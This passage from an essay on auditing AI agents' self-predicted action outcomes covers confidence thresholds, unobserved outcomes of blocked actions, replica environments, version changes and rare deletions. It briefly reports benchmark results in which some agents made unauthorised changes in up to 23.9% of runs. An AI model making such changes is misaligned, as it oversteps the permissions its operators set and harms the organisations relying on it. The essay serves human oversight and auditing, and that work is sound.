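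A second response is to raise the confidence the agent needs to act alone in this slice, so that it asks more often. This helps if correct predictions there still tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Ko and colleagues already use different thresholds for different predicted outcomes. Their agent accepts a predicted success at a confidence of 0.50 or more, but a predicted crash only at 0.56 or 0.83, depending on the search method. Checking a predicted crash takes little time because a failing program usually stops within seconds, while a successful one may train for hours.

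For one search method, a gate that skipped runs based on confidence needed 19% less execution time than one that skipped runs at random, and the final results were similar. An auditor could test a new review rule against random review of the same number of actions.

The third response is to withdraw the action type until more tests are complete. This makes sense when the action is irreversible and its test result is undecided, because waiting does less harm than one bad error.

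### Blocked actions have no observed outcome

If a reviewer blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the agent's prediction was right. Suppose an agent makes 200 predictions in a slice with a mean confidence of 0.96, and a reviewer blocks the 50 actions that look most dangerous. Of the 150 that run, 144 predictions are right, so the accuracy in the log is also 0.96. The true accuracy across all 200 could be anywhere from 0.72, if the other 50 predictions were all wrong, to 0.97, if they were all right.

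In MLE-World, the agent skips the real run when its confidence is high, so the missing outcomes are mostly those of confident predictions, and silent failures would be among them. Ko and colleagues could still measure accuracy at every level of confidence because all 1,700 of their test programs had actually run. In live use, an auditor would also need to run a random sample of the skipped programs.

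For actions that are too risky to run, the auditor needs a replica of the environment. Pysklo and colleagues build replicas from public documentation and test them against the real services. But they aim to match the real services' behaviour only on the requests their benchmark uses, and a blocked action may well be an unusual request. They also leave out effects the agent can't see, such as notifications, although an unwanted notification to a customer may be what the reviewer feared.

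A replica built from public documentation would lack a company's own workflows, which cause many of the effects that agents fail to predict. A copy of the company's system, with its workflows running and its outgoing messages disabled, would allow a better test. The auditor can check the copy by running some permitted actions in both the copy and the original and comparing the changes.

When errors do little harm and can be reversed, the review system can also let a random 10% of the actions it would normally block go ahead, and the auditor can count each of those outcomes ten times. The resulting estimate for the whole slice is unbiased, but it is noisy because a few outcomes account for most of the total weight.

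### New versions of the agent

A new model or prompt changes which actions an agent takes. Suppose an agent correctly predicts the effects of closing a ticket 95% of the time for isolated tickets and 60% of the time for linked ones. If the share of linked tickets rises from 10% to 40%, its overall accuracy on ticket closures falls from 91.5% to 81%, even though its accuracy on each kind of ticket hasn't changed.

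The auditor can compare two versions on the same logged actions, as with the frozen pockets described earlier, and test the difference between their errors on each action. This removes the variation in how hard the actions are to predict.

The audit also needs fresh runs, because the old log can't cover actions that only the new version takes, and versions may differ a lot in what they do. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 completed nearly the same share of tasks (88.1% and 87.6%), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4. The fresh runs could follow the design of *Δτ-Bench* (2026), which evaluates tasks across successive versions with changing sets of tools, starts each task from a defined database state, and records which entries the agent inserts, updates or deletes.

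### From test environments to deployment

Predictions can get much worse in an environment that the model hasn't learned. MLE-World matched the real output of 77.9% of new programs for familiar tasks, but only 53.3% for three tasks left out of its training. Harder tasks probably don't explain the drop, because two larger models without this training did about as well on the three new tasks as on the familiar ones. Ko and colleagues don't report how confidence changed, so it's unclear whether the model stayed confident as its accuracy fell.

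The slices found in a test environment may also not carry over to deployment. "Closing a ticket that has linked tickets" is a problem only where a workflow acts on the link. One company may have no such workflow, and another may have one that makes closing isolated tickets risky instead. A slice found in testing is therefore a hypothesis about deployment, and a test that finds no such slices doesn't guarantee that deployment has none.

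One way to check is a trial period in which the agent states its predictions and confidences but a person approves every action. For each slice, the auditor compares the confidence gap on the actions that run with the test result. After the trial, a small random sample of confident actions should still be fully labeled, because a workflow change can create a new silent failure even if the agent does not change.

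### Crossings too rare to test

Some combinations will never have enough data. About a quarter of the 224 tasks in Agent-Diff involve deleting something, but only 7% of the 57 tasks in Linear do, or about four. The 76.1% figure for ambiguous requests about linked items comes from 88 runs of just eight tasks, probably built from two templates.

To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 300 independent predictions with no errors. If an agent permanently deletes a customer account five times a year, collecting that many predictions about deletions would take 60 years.

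An auditor can create more cases by running similar deletion tasks in a replica of the system, varying the account, the linked records and the wording of the request. Three hundred of these deletions would reveal a common error, but not one that depends on a condition the replica lacks. Until the auditor has run them, a person should approve each deletion, however confident the agent is.
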